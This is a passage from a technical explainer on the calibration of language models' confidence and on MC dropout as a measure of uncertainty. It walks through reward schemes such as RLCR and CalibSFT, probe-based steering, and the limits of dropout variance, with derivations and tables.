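Kadavath and colleagues had seen the same thing in models trained on human preferences, and found that a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected the calibration on three tests. With two options, that temperature turns a probability of 0.9 into 0.71 and one of 0.99 into 0.86. Reinforcement learning seems to have mainly made those models' probabilities too extreme, with less effect on their order.

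Other researchers prompted models to state their confidence as a number. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) summarizes two of these studies. Katherine Tian and colleagues (2023) found that the stated confidence of models trained on human preferences could be better calibrated than their token probabilities, although it was still too high with simple prompts. Miao Xiong and colleagues (2023) compared several ways of asking and found poor calibration with all of them. Tian's result is less surprising given the GPT-4 plots, since post-training had probably already made the token probabilities used for comparison less well calibrated.

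### Why predicting the next token tends to calibrate

During pretraining, the loss for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. Suppose a certain continuation follows a certain context a fraction $q$ of the time, and the model gives it probability $p$. The expected loss is

$$L(p) = -q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

Its derivative, $-q/p + (1-q)/(1-p)$, is zero exactly when $p = q$. The logarithmic loss is therefore a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score, and a model that minimized it perfectly would have token probabilities equal to the true frequencies.

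Real models don't reach that minimum, but Kalai and colleagues show that a weaker form of calibration needs much less. Take all the texts to which the model gives a probability above some threshold. Let their total probability be $\hat{P}$ according to the model and $P$ in the training data. Now multiply the model's probabilities for these texts by a factor $s$, and rescale everything so that the total is 1 again. Apart from a constant, the loss becomes

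$$L(s) = -P\log s + \log\bigl(1 + (s-1)\hat{P}\bigr)$$

and its slope at $s = 1$ is $\hat{P} - P$. If the model gives these texts a total of 0.9 and the data give them 0.8, the slope is 0.1, so making $s$ slightly smaller would reduce the loss. A model flexible enough to make this simple adjustment should therefore finish training with only a small gap. As Kalai and colleagues note, this is weaker than a low ECE because it concerns a single threshold.

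A calibrated base model's probabilities match frequencies in its training text, so it can give a common misconception a high probability. Calibration also doesn't prevent false statements. If the model has no information about someone's birthday, it should give each date a probability of about 1/365, so any date it samples is almost certainly wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error rate for such arbitrary facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

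### How rewards for right answers undo it

Suppose a question has two options and, given what the model has learned, A has a 60% chance of being right and B has a 40% chance. A calibrated model samples A 60% of the time. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the model's expected reward is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Always choosing A would raise this to 0.6, so reinforcement learning pushes the model's probability of choosing A toward 1, while A's chance of being right stays at 60%. Rewards based on human preferences have the same effect, since the model earns the most by always giving the response with the highest reward.

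A reward based only on whether the answer is right does not depend on the model's stated confidence, so training with it does not correct exaggerated confidence. It also favors guessing over writing "I don't know", because a guess might earn a point and "I don't know" earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined score answers this way. The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit for admitting uncertainty.

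Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the instructions and subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, which is nine points at a threshold of 0.9. Answering then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above $t$. Apart from its scale, this is the rule used to compare Models A and B in the first section. Kalai and colleagues argue from incentives, and did not train models under both kinds of scoring to measure the difference.

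### A reward that makes honest probabilities optimal

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) did change the reward, in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), has the model write an answer and a confidence $c$, and subtracts the Brier score from the usual reward:

$$R = y - (c - y)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

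$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - \bigl[p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2\bigr]$$

The expression in brackets is the expected Brier score, which equals $(c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$. Substituting this gives

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p^2 - (c-p)^2$$

The first term doesn't depend on $c$, and the second lowers the reward unless $c = p$. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.36 at a stated confidence of 0.6, 0.27 at 0.9 and 0.20 at 1.

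The formula also favors the answer most likely to be right, because the expected reward is $p^2$ when the reported confidence equals $p$. With the Brier term alone, the expected reward would be $-p(1-p)$, which reaches its maximum of zero when $p$ is either 0 or 1, so a model could get the maximum reward by giving absurd answers with 0% confidence.

Replacing the Brier term with a logarithmic one brings the problem back. An answer with a 60% chance of being correct, reported at 60% confidence, would earn an average of $0.6 + 0.6\log 0.6 + 0.4\log 0.4 \approx -0.07$. This is less than the zero earned by an absurd answer reported at 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues prove that giving correctness enough weight prevents this for any bounded scoring rule, but the logarithmic penalty is unbounded.

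A reward can't make a model report information it doesn't have. If nothing inside the model separates its right answers from its wrong ones, its best policy is to report its overall accuracy as its confidence every time, as Model A did.

### What the calibration reward changed

Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions adapted from HotpotQA. Each question came with eight paragraphs, and answering it properly required facts from two of them. The researchers had removed one of those two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model would often lack information it needed. They trained one copy with a right-wrong reward and another with the calibration reward, then tested both copies on HotpotQA and six other question sets. The last column of the table gives the ECE each model would have if it always stated 100% confidence.

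| Test | Training reward | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | ECE if always certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| HotpotQA | Right-wrong | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| HotpotQA | Calibration | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| Six other sets | None (base model) | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Six other sets | Right-wrong | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
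| Six other sets | Calibration | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.44 |

The paper concludes that ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration. Measured by ECE, this is true on every dataset except HotpotQA, where the right-wrong reward lowered ECE from 0.53 to 0.37. But the model would have scored the same 0.37 by always reporting complete certainty. It had become more accurate, but its AUROC fell to chance, which means its stated confidence no longer helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones, as it had to a small degree before training.

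The comparison is somewhat unfair to the right-wrong model, which was never trained to state a confidence. The researchers got a number from it by adding a sentence to the end of its output, whereas the RLCR model first wrote an analysis of its uncertainty. ECE on HotpotQA was 0.34 for the right-wrong model and 0.03 for the RLCR model when both wrote the analysis, and 0.37 and 0.09 when neither did. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward.

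After right-wrong training, the model's token probabilities still carried some information about correctness that its stated confidence lacked. On HotpotQA, the average probability of the tokens in its answers had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly better than the RLCR model's stated confidence. This may not be a general rule, because the same measure did hardly better than chance (0.52) for a model trained and tested on mathematics.

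Calibration also transferred only partly to unfamiliar questions, where an ECE of 0.21 was a large improvement on 0.46 but still a large error. When the RLCR model tried the same unfamiliar question repeatedly, it often gave high confidence to several conflicting answers, so the confidences added up to more than 1.

### Habits that training rarely disturbs

A model can only learn from the confidences it states during training. In their study of verbalized confidence priors, Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses to each mathematics problem from three post-trained models, Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. All three nearly always stated one of a few high values, even when they were wrong, and stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of responses.

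To see why this matters, suppose the model chooses between possible confidences $c_i$ with probabilities $\pi_i$, which come from logits $\eta_i$ through the softmax. Let $u_i$ be the expected reward for stating $c_i$, and let $J$ be the average reward over all the choices. The training signal for each logit is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

The factor $\pi_i$ means that a confidence the model rarely reports receives a weak signal, even if it would score well. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model reports 0.95 in 99% of its responses and 0.30 in the other 1%. The expected Brier scores are 0.63 for 0.95 and 0.21 for 0.30, where lower is better. The score for 0.30 is 0.42 lower than the average, but its signal is only 0.01 × 0.42 = 0.004. If the model reported each value half the time, the signal would be 0.106, about 25 times stronger.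 Training also estimates these signals from a limited number of responses. With 32 responses to a question, the number Damani and colleagues used, there is a 72% chance that none of them reports 0.30.

When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, ECE fell but the model kept reporting very few distinct confidence values. Its accuracy was 39% lower on a harder set of problems (MinervaMath) than on an easier one (MATH-500), but its average confidence was only 10% lower. They report that AUROC did not improve during this training, yet in their test results the average AUROC on mathematics was 0.72 for the original model and 0.82 after RLCR. The model still seems to learn to give correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones, but more slowly because it reports so few values.

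The remedy, CalibSFT, teaches the model a wider range of confidences before reinforcement learning starts. It samples 50 responses to each question and gives each response a target halfway between the question's success rate and the response's own correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 30 of the 50 are right, right responses get a target of 0.8 and wrong ones get 0.3, so the average across all 50 still equals the success rate of 0.6. It then selects training examples so that every target value appears equally often. The model learns only the confidence from wrong responses, not their faulty reasoning.

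Adding CalibSFT before RLCR lowered ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on general questions, which were not part of the training. AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.86 on mathematics and from 0.69 to 0.71 on general questions. CalibSFT also improved four other reward schemes without reducing accuracy on average. Without reinforcement learning, CalibSFT nearly halved ECE on general questions but lowered AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61. The model had learned to state lower confidence on unfamiliar material, but it had become worse at giving wrong answers lower confidence than correct ones.

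### Steering the stated number toward an internal signal

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) looked for information about correctness in the hidden state, the list of numbers that each layer of the network computes for each token. They used Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and did not change the models' weights.

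The researchers had each model answer every question 50 times and recorded the share of right answers. They then fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, to predict that share before the model began to answer. In the Qwen base model, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy across groups of questions. A second probe predicted the confidence that the model stated when asked for only a number.

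Each probe's weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, and the two directions were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity below 0.04. Directions in such large spaces are often nearly at right angles by chance, and two probes can give correlated outputs even when their directions are perpendicular. Miao and Ungar therefore also compared sets of ten directions for each quantity, and found them nearly as far apart as random sets. They conclude that the network encodes how likely it is to be right but does not use this when it writes a confidence.

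The researchers then changed the model's stated confidence by steering, which means adding a vector to the hidden state while the model writes. To find the vector, they asked the model for its confidence under 11 instructions, some urging caution and others boldness. They subtracted the average hidden state when the model reported low confidence from the average when it reported high confidence. On mathematics problems, adding different multiples of this vector moved Mistral's average confidence from its normal 65% down to 23% or up to 99%.

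The complete method uses the accuracy probe to predict the chance of success on a question, then steers the model by the amount that should make it state that number. On mathematics problems, ECE fell from 14.9% to 3.7% for Llama, from 35.1% to 3.3% for Mistral and from 36.0% to 10.7% for Qwen. Miao and Ungar describe this as a four- to sevenfold improvement, but these figures give ratios of 4.0, 10.6 and 3.4.

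These figures don't show that the models learned to report their confidence, because the estimate comes from a probe that the researchers fitted using the right answers, and steering only makes the model write that estimate down. Printing the probe's output directly might have worked as well, but the researchers didn't include this in their comparison. The test was also easier than usual because it compared the average of 50 stated confidences with the share of right answers in 50 attempts. Averaging removes much of the noise of single answers and makes the scores hard to compare with those of Damani and colleagues.

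### Teaching Gemma 3 4B from its own samples

Cacioli's experiment used a smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, and a preregistered plan with a stopping rule. At the start, 97.7% of the model's stated confidences on trivia questions were at the top of the scale. These confidences had an AUROC of 0.554, while probes on the hidden states reached up to 0.837.

Cacioli planned to sample ten answers to each of 2,000 questions and train the model to state a confidence based on how many were right according to the answer key. Cacioli calls this target self-consistency, but it doesn't measure how many of the answers agreed with each other. If the model gave the same wrong answer ten times, the target was 5%, whereas a measure of agreement would have given 100%. The ten-sample count predicted which answers were right with an AUROC of 0.999 because it was calculated using the answer key.

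The registered version kept only the questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid teaching the model false answers. This left 1,107 questions, nearly all with confidence targets close to 95%, and the model learned to report high confidence every time. AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. The result met the condition for stopping.

After seeing this failure, Cacioli removed the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions. AUROC on new trivia questions rose to 0.774. Training with the same targets shuffled among the questions gave an AUROC of only 0.501, so the improvement depended on matching each question with the right target.

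The trained model reported almost only two confidence values. It stated 95% for 498 answers, of which 77.1% were right, and 5% for 494 answers, of which 22.3% were right. This gives an ECE of about 0.18. The values separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well but were much too extreme as probabilities, probably because either none or all of the ten answers were right for 85% of the training questions.

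Accuracy on trivia again fell to about 50%. Training on wrong answers can't be the main reason, since the filtered version had lost just as much. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test absent from the training, accuracy rose from 54.2% to 77.4% and AUROC from 0.535 to 0.616. A gain of 23 points from training on 2,000 trivia questions is doubtful. The model had also changed the format of its answers, so Cacioli had to use a different program to read them. The result comes from one model and one training run.

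### Does the number report an internal estimate?

Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026) argue in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* that models learn to express confidence by imitation, because training on text teaches them how people sound when they are sure, but not how often such people are right. They offer no experiment of their own to support this, and they work for a company that promotes a different kind of model. But their account fits the confidence reported by models that were not trained to report it accurately. Gemma's numbers were nearly always at the top of the scale, and the right-wrong model in Damani and colleagues' experiment reported near certainty whether it was right or wrong.

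Some evidence also suggests that stated confidence reflects something inside the model other than its chance of being right. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes an experiment by Dharshan Kumaran in which models answered a question, stated a confidence, and later chose whether to submit the answer or abstain. Stated confidence predicted that choice better than it predicted correctness, and steering along the direction for stated confidence changed how often the models abstained. In those models, stated confidence was closer to a decision to stand by the answer than to an estimate of accuracy. Even the link between stated confidence and what a model chooses to do can be weak, since the frontier models in the previous section often bet against their own stated probabilities.

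Like Miao and Ungar, several studies find a better signal than stated confidence. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that linear probes beat stated confidence in all three domains it tests, though only modestly in mathematics. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) finds that a probe has a much lower ECE than a reasoning model's stated confidence, and proposes teaching the model to state the probe's value.

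Whether this signal is self-knowledge is less clear, because a probe can score well just by detecting hard questions. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), hidden states predicted correctness at most about 3 percentage points better than simple features of the prompt, including the category of question. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that ten features of the visible answer text matched or beat probes in ordinary use. However, *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) compared right and wrong answers to the same question, which difficulty can't distinguish, and found that hidden states still could.

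People sound less sure about obscure subjects, so a model that merely imitated them would also state lower confidence on hard questions and score above chance on AUROC. Good discrimination across a mixed set of questions, such as the better models showed on ConfidenceBench, therefore doesn't rule out imitation. Lower confidence in wrong answers than in right ones of the same difficulty would be stronger evidence of an internal estimate. To test for this, Cacioli grouped questions by how often the retrained Gemma model got them right, and found no reliable improvement within the groups.

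The evidence suggests that the confidence small open models state by default is more likely to come from habit than from any measurement of their chance of being right. Training with calibration rewards can turn that number into a real estimate of this chance, most reliably on questions like those used in training. But the new estimate may largely reflect how hard the question is, which would leave the model with little ability to recognize a particular mistake.

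## What dropout variance measures, shown in small networks

Dropout variance measures how far a network's output moves when we randomly switch off parts of it. It might seem to reflect a network's knowledge more directly than stated confidence, which is text and so depends on what the model has learned to write. Small networks are a good place to test this because we can choose the right answer ourselves and, in the simplest case, calculate the variance by hand.

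### Dropout in training

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives from the previous layer by weights, adds up the results, and usually applies a simple function to the sum. Dropout is a training technique meant to reduce overfitting, which happens when a network fits accidental details of its training examples and does worse on new ones. On each training pass, the software sets each unit's output to zero with a fixed probability, called the dropout rate. It makes a new random choice of units to drop for every example, so the network can't learn to depend on one particular unit.

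Dropout normally stops when training ends. At a dropout rate of 0.2, each unit contributes to only 80% of the training passes, so the software multiplies the weights by 0.8 afterwards to keep the outputs about the same size. The finished network then always gives the same output for the same input.

### MC dropout step by step

MC dropout keeps the random switching on after training. Gal and Ghahramani (2015) set out the procedure in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, which appeared at a conference the following year:

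1. Take a network trained with dropout, and an input.
2. Run $T$ forward passes on that input, drawing a new set of dropped units each time.
3. Average the $T$ outputs and use the average as the prediction.
4. Calculate the variance of the $T$ outputs and use it as the measure of uncertainty.

If $f_t$ is the output of pass $t$, the two results are

$$\bar f = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t, \qquad s^2 = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} (f_t - \bar f)^2$$

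When the network predicts a quantity, the full method adds a constant to $s^2$ to account for noise in the data. The constant is the same for every input, so it doesn't help distinguish unreliable predictions from reliable ones.

The method needs no retraining, which explains much of its popularity. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes for their plots but found that ten were enough for a reasonable estimate.

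Repeated dropout passes through a classifier give a spread of scores for each class. Gal and Ghahramani ran 100 passes on each of 12 rotated images of a handwritten 1. The network classified the first five images as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7. Around the middle of the rotation, the scores for the competing digits overlapped widely. A single pass could give "5" a high probability, but the spread showed that the answer was doubtful.

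### The Bayesian argument

Ordinary training produces one set of weights. Bayesian statistics instead assigns a probability to every possible set. It starts from a prior distribution and uses the training data to turn it into a posterior distribution, which favors weights that fit the data well. Writing $\omega$ for all the weights and $D$ for the data, the prediction for an input $x$ averages over the posterior:

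$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \omega)\, p(\omega \mid D)\, d\omega$$

All the plausible sets of weights give similar outputs where examples are plentiful, but their outputs differ where examples are scarce. The variance of the output across the posterior therefore measures epistemic uncertainty.

Nobody can calculate this posterior exactly for a network of realistic size. A common way to approximate it is variational inference, which finds the distribution $q(\omega)$ in a simpler family that is closest to the posterior. Closeness is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.

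Gal and Ghahramani chose a family that corresponds to dropout. Each weight matrix has the form

$$W_i = M_i \,\text{diag}(z_i), \qquad z_{ij} \sim \text{Bernoulli}(p_i)$$

where training sets the numbers in $M_i$, and each $z_{ij}$ is 1 with probability $p_i$ and 0 otherwise. The weights leaving a unit therefore either all have their learned values or are all zero. Drawing from $q$ is the same as dropping units at random.

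After some approximations, finding the best $q$ comes down to minimizing

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} E(y_i, \hat y_i) + \lambda \sum_{i} \left(\lVert M_i \rVert^2 + \lVert b_i \rVert^2\right)$$

where $E$ is the error on one example with random units dropped, and the $b_i$ are constants that the layers add. The second term is weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. People who trained with dropout and weight decay were already minimizing this formula. On this reading, they had been doing approximate Bayesian inference without knowing it, and the variance across passes approximates the variance across the posterior. The posterior in question belongs to a deep Gaussian process, a stack of models that each assign probabilities to whole functions.

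The argument shows that training looks for the closest distribution in the dropout family, but even the closest one may still be a poor match. In the appendix to their paper, Gal and Ghahramani say that the dropout model "is not calibrated", and that its uncertainty can grow with the size of the data values. They suggest comparing a new input's standard deviation with those of the training inputs. A standard deviation of 5 is a warning if most others lie between 0.2 and 2, but reassuring if most lie between 10 and 15.

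### A network that can be solved by hand

Verdoja and Kyrki (2021) analyze perhaps the simplest possible case in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, correcting and extending earlier work by Ian Osband. Their network has $K$ weights and no varying input. Its output is the sum of the weights that survive dropout:

$$f = \sum_{k=1}^{K} d_k w_k$$

Each $d_k$ is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, so the dropout rate is $1-p$. All the weights play the same part, so training should bring them to the same value $w$. The number of surviving weights then has mean $Kp$ and variance $Kp(1-p)$, which gives

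$$\mathbb{E}[f] = wKp, \qquad \text{Var}[f] = w^2Kp(1-p)$$

Training minimizes the average squared difference between $f$ and the targets. That equals $\mathbb{E}[(f-\bar y)^2]$, where $\bar y$ is the average target, plus the variance of the targets. The variance of the targets doesn't depend on $w$, so it has no effect on the best weight. What remains is

$$\mathbb{E}[(f-\bar y)^2] = w^2Kp(1-p) + (wKp - \bar y)^2$$

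Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives the best weight, and putting it back into the formulas for $f$ gives the mean and variance at the end of training:

$$w = \frac{\bar y}{Kp + 1 - p}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[f] = \frac{Kp\,\bar y}{Kp+1-p}, \qquad \text{Var}[f] = \frac{Kp(1-p)\,\bar y^2}{(Kp+1-p)^2}$$

With 500 weights, a dropout rate of 0.2 and an average target of 10, the denominator $Kp+1-p$ is 400.2. Each weight is therefore about 0.025, and the outputs across dropout passes have a mean of 9.995 and a variance of $8{,}000/400.2^2 \approx 0.050$, a standard deviation of 0.22.

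The formulas don't include the number of examples or their spread. Verdoja and Kyrki checked this by training the network on two sets of 3,200 random numbers with a mean of 10, one with a standard deviation of 1 and the other with a standard deviation of 10. (They write the second set as $\mathcal{N}(10, 10)$, which would usually mean a variance of 10, but in the text they give $\sigma = 10$.) They measured the variance over a million passes.

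| Dropout rate | Standard deviation of the data | Variance by formula | Measured variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.050 | 0.058 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 0.050 | 0.076 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.199 | 0.214 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.199 | 0.249 |

Unequal weights are a more likely cause of the differences between formula and measurement than sampling noise, which is Verdoja and Kyrki's explanation. A million passes leave a sampling error of only about 0.1%. With unequal weights, the variance is $p(1-p)\sum_k w_k^2$, which is larger than for equal weights with the same average, and noisy targets probably kept the weights changing until training stopped. The effect is small in any case, since making the data ten times as spread out raised the measured variance by less than a third.

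By contrast, if we estimate a mean from $n$ examples with standard deviation $\sigma$, our real uncertainty, measured as expected squared error, is $\sigma^2/n$.

| Examples | Standard deviation of the data | $\sigma^2/n$ | Dropout variance by formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,200 | 1 | 0.0003 | 0.05 |
| 3,200 | 10 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 32 | 10 | 3.1 | 0.05 |

Dropout variance is 160 times too large for the 3,200 tightly grouped examples and about 60 times too small for the 32 scattered ones. It doesn't fall as data accumulate, which a measure of epistemic uncertainty has to do.

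Dropout variance depends on choices unrelated to the evidence. Using 50 weights instead of 500 raises the variance from 0.05 to 0.50. The variance is also proportional to $\bar y^2$, so it depends on where the scale puts zero. A network that learns a temperature of 20 °C has a standard deviation of 0.45 degrees, but with the same data in kelvins, where 20 °C is 293, the standard deviation is 6.6 kelvins.

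Larger networks in the same paper behaved similarly. Verdoja and Kyrki trained a small non-linear network on 32,000 noisy examples of a constant function. When the last layer could add a learned constant to its output, training stored the answer there and set the weights to zero. Dropout then had no effect on the output, so the variance was zero even though the data were noisy. Without the added constant, the variance was the same for every input and grew with the dropout rate. On functions that rise and fall, the variance was larger where the output was larger. Verdoja and Kyrki suggest using dropout only in the inner layers when outputs vary widely, because later non-linear layers can weaken this link between variance and output size.

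### A posterior made of separate points

Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) argue in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* that MC dropout is essentially not Bayesian. If dropout can switch each of $P$ weights on or off, $q$ puts all its probability on at most $2^P$ settings of the weights.

They illustrate this with a curve built from ten overlapping bumps, each with its own weight. Dropout allows $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ versions of the fitted curve. None was the true curve, so dropout gave it zero probability. A normal distribution over the weights would have given it some probability density. Dropout's distribution consists of separate points whatever the true posterior looks like, even if the posterior has a single smooth peak.

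Giving the exact true value zero probability matters little in practice, because the possible outputs of the one-layer network above are only 0.025 apart. The larger problem is that outputs near the true value can be rare. If the true value is 12, a pass has to keep about 480 of the 500 weights to get close to it, but the average pass keeps 400, with a standard deviation of 9.

So where $q$ has its probability matters more than the fact that it consists of points. Le Folgoc and colleagues have a stronger objection here, which is that a weight's variance doesn't depend on how precisely the data determine the weight. A weight with learned value $\hat\theta$ is either $\hat\theta$ or 0, so its variance is $p(1-p)\hat\theta^2$. This depends only on the weight's size and on a dropout rate that somebody chose, often to maximize accuracy. In Bayesian terms, the method draws the pattern of dropped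 weights from a prior and never updates that prior with the data. This is why the one-layer network has the same variance with 32 examples as with 3,200.

### An error that every pass shares

Suppose the 3,200 targets are readings from a faulty thermometer that average 10 degrees when the true temperature is 12. The network trains on the same numbers as before, so its dropout passes still average 9.995 with a standard deviation of 0.22. The true temperature is about nine standard deviations from that average. Anyone who took the average plus or minus two standard deviations as a plausible range would get 9.5 to 10.4 degrees.

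To see how much of the error the variance captures, let $t$ be the true value and write $f - t$ as $(f - \mathbb{E}[f]) + (\mathbb{E}[f] - t)$. When we square this and average over passes, the cross term disappears because $f - \mathbb{E}[f]$ averages zero. That leaves

$$\mathbb{E}[(f-t)^2] = \underbrace{(\mathbb{E}[f]-t)^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{\text{Var}[f]}_{\text{variance}}$$

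For the thermometer, the squared bias is $(9.995-12)^2 = 4.02$ and the variance is 0.05. The expected squared error is 4.07, and variance makes up about 1% of it.

Only the bias depends on the true value. If the real temperature were 10 instead of 12, the bias would almost vanish, but every pass would give the same output as before. A calculation that uses only the passes therefore cannot distinguish an accurate network from one that is 2 degrees off. Adding the constant for noise in the data would widen the range by the same amount in both cases.

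The expected squared error of an average over $T$ dropout passes is the squared bias plus $\text{Var}[f]/T$, so running more passes shrinks the variance term but leaves the bias unchanged.

| Passes | Typical error in the estimated variance | Expected squared error of the averaged prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 47% | 4.025 |
| 100 | 14% | 4.021 |
| 1,000 | 4% | 4.020 |

With 1,000 passes we know the variance to within a few percent, and the prediction is still 2 degrees too low.

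Predictions can be biased even when the data are correct. Suppose the thermometer works and the true temperature is 10, but training uses strong weight decay, a penalty of $80\sum_k w_k^2$. The best weight falls from 0.025 to 0.020, and the passes centre on 8.0. Because the variance is proportional to $w^2$, it falls from 0.050 to 0.032, so the apparent uncertainty shrinks even though the prediction is worse.

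*Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) extends this argument to other networks and measures of error. For any proper scoring rule, the expected loss is the sum of the noise in the data, a bias term and a variance term. Common methods estimate epistemic uncertainty from variance alone and leave out bias, which can't be measured without knowing the truth, so their estimates are best treated as lower bounds.

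Their main example fits ensembles, groups of separately trained networks, to a curve that wiggles quickly on the left and has a simple shape but noisy data on the right. Regularization, which includes penalties such as weight decay, kept the networks from learning the wiggles. The networks made much the same errors on the left, so they disagreed little and the estimated epistemic uncertainty stayed low. The errors raised the estimate of noise instead, although the data on the left had almost no noise.

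Comparing predictions with held-out data can reveal bias, as it does for the wiggly curve and for excessive weight decay. It wouldn't reveal the faulty thermometer's bias if the held-out readings came from the same thermometer, because they would also average 10.

A reply by Hoarau (2026), in *Can we trust our models?*, defines a condition under which the variance can be taken at face value. Take a yes-or-no question, and group together all inputs for which the passes give the same distribution of probabilities, with mean $\Delta$ and variance $V$. Let $r$ be the share of the group for which the answer is yes. The expected squared gap between $r$ and the probability from a single pass is

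$$(r-\Delta)^2 + V$$

Hoarau calls the model epistemically calibrated if this gap equals $V$ in every group, which requires $r = \Delta$. The variance then accounts for the whole error because there is no group-level bias. Inputs within a group can still have different true probabilities.

Hoarau proves that in an epistemically calibrated model, the spread gives no information about the outcome beyond what the mean gives, so adding variance to the mean doesn't help find mistakes. If one group has a mean of 0.7 with clustered passes and another has a mean of 0.7 with scattered passes, the answer is yes 70% of the time in both. If the scattered group contains more errors, the variance is useful, but the model isn't epistemically calibrated. Hoarau presents the result as complementary to that of Jiménez and colleagues. Both agree that the outputs alone can't establish the absence of bias, since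 testing for epistemic calibration also requires labelled outcomes.

### Variance across a gap in the data

Bayesian uncertainty should rise where training examples are missing, even between two regions with plenty of them. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) proved in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* that dropout variance can't rise between two such regions in a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, each of which outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise.

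The proof extends the formula for unequal weights. If hidden unit $i$ outputs $h_i(x)$ for input $x$, and dropout acts only on the hidden units, then

$$\text{Var}[f(x)] = p(1-p)\sum_i w_i^2\, h_i(x)^2$$

Along any line through the inputs, $h_i(x)$ is zero on one side of some point and linear on the other. Its square is convex, meaning that between any two points on the curve, it never rises above the straight line joining them. A sum of convex curves is also convex, so the dropout variance inside a gap can't exceed the larger of the variances at its two edges.

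No choice of dropout rate, training data or prior removes this limit, which comes from dropout rather than the network itself. When Foong and colleagues applied a slow but much more accurate method of Bayesian inference to the same kind of network, uncertainty did rise between two clusters of data.

Foong and colleagues also proved that networks with a second hidden layer don't have this restriction. They can approximate any continuous pattern of means and variances as closely as desired, as long as dropout isn't applied to the inputs. But training has to find suitable weights, and deeper networks still failed in similar ways in their experiments.

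An experiment in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation* (Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik, December 2025) agrees with this result. Networks with two hidden layers of 32 ReLU units and a dropout rate of 0.15 were trained to learn a smooth curve from 15, 50 or 150 noisy points. The inputs ran from −1.3 to 1.3, with no training points between −0.5 and 0.5.

A Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network with weights sampled from the posterior both became less certain inside the gap and beyond the ends of the data. MC dropout's variance stayed nearly constant across the whole range. Noisier data raised the dropout variance, but it still didn't increase in the gap. With two inputs and a hole in the middle of the data, the dropout network made large errors in the hole, but its variance was no higher there than elsewhere.

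Combining networks trained from different random starting points gave a profile much closer to those of the Bayesian methods. The networks' predictions agreed where they had data and differed where they had none. Training the networks without dropout brought the profile even closer, so most of the improvement seems to come from the different starting points. This method requires training several networks instead of one.

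An ensemble still can't reveal an error that all its members share. If we trained a hundred copies of the one-layer network on the faulty thermometer's readings, they would all centre on 9.995.

The result seems to conflict with an experiment by Gal and Ghahramani, who trained much larger ReLU networks on atmospheric carbon dioxide measurements. Dropout variance grew as predictions moved further beyond the data, but it stayed bounded in networks with tanh units. The formula for one hidden layer may explain both results. A ReLU unit's output keeps growing as the input moves away from the data, and the variance grows with the square of that output. A tanh unit's output levels off for large inputs, which limits the variance. Rising variance far from the data may therefore reflect larger outputs inside the network more than a lack of evidence.

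Djupskås and colleagues say that more experiments are needed before rejecting MC dropout altogether. Their networks were small, and the Gaussian process had an advantage because its built-in smoothness assumption suited the one-dimensional curve. But the test was also easy, and a method for measuring missing knowledge ought to do well on it.

### What tuning can repair

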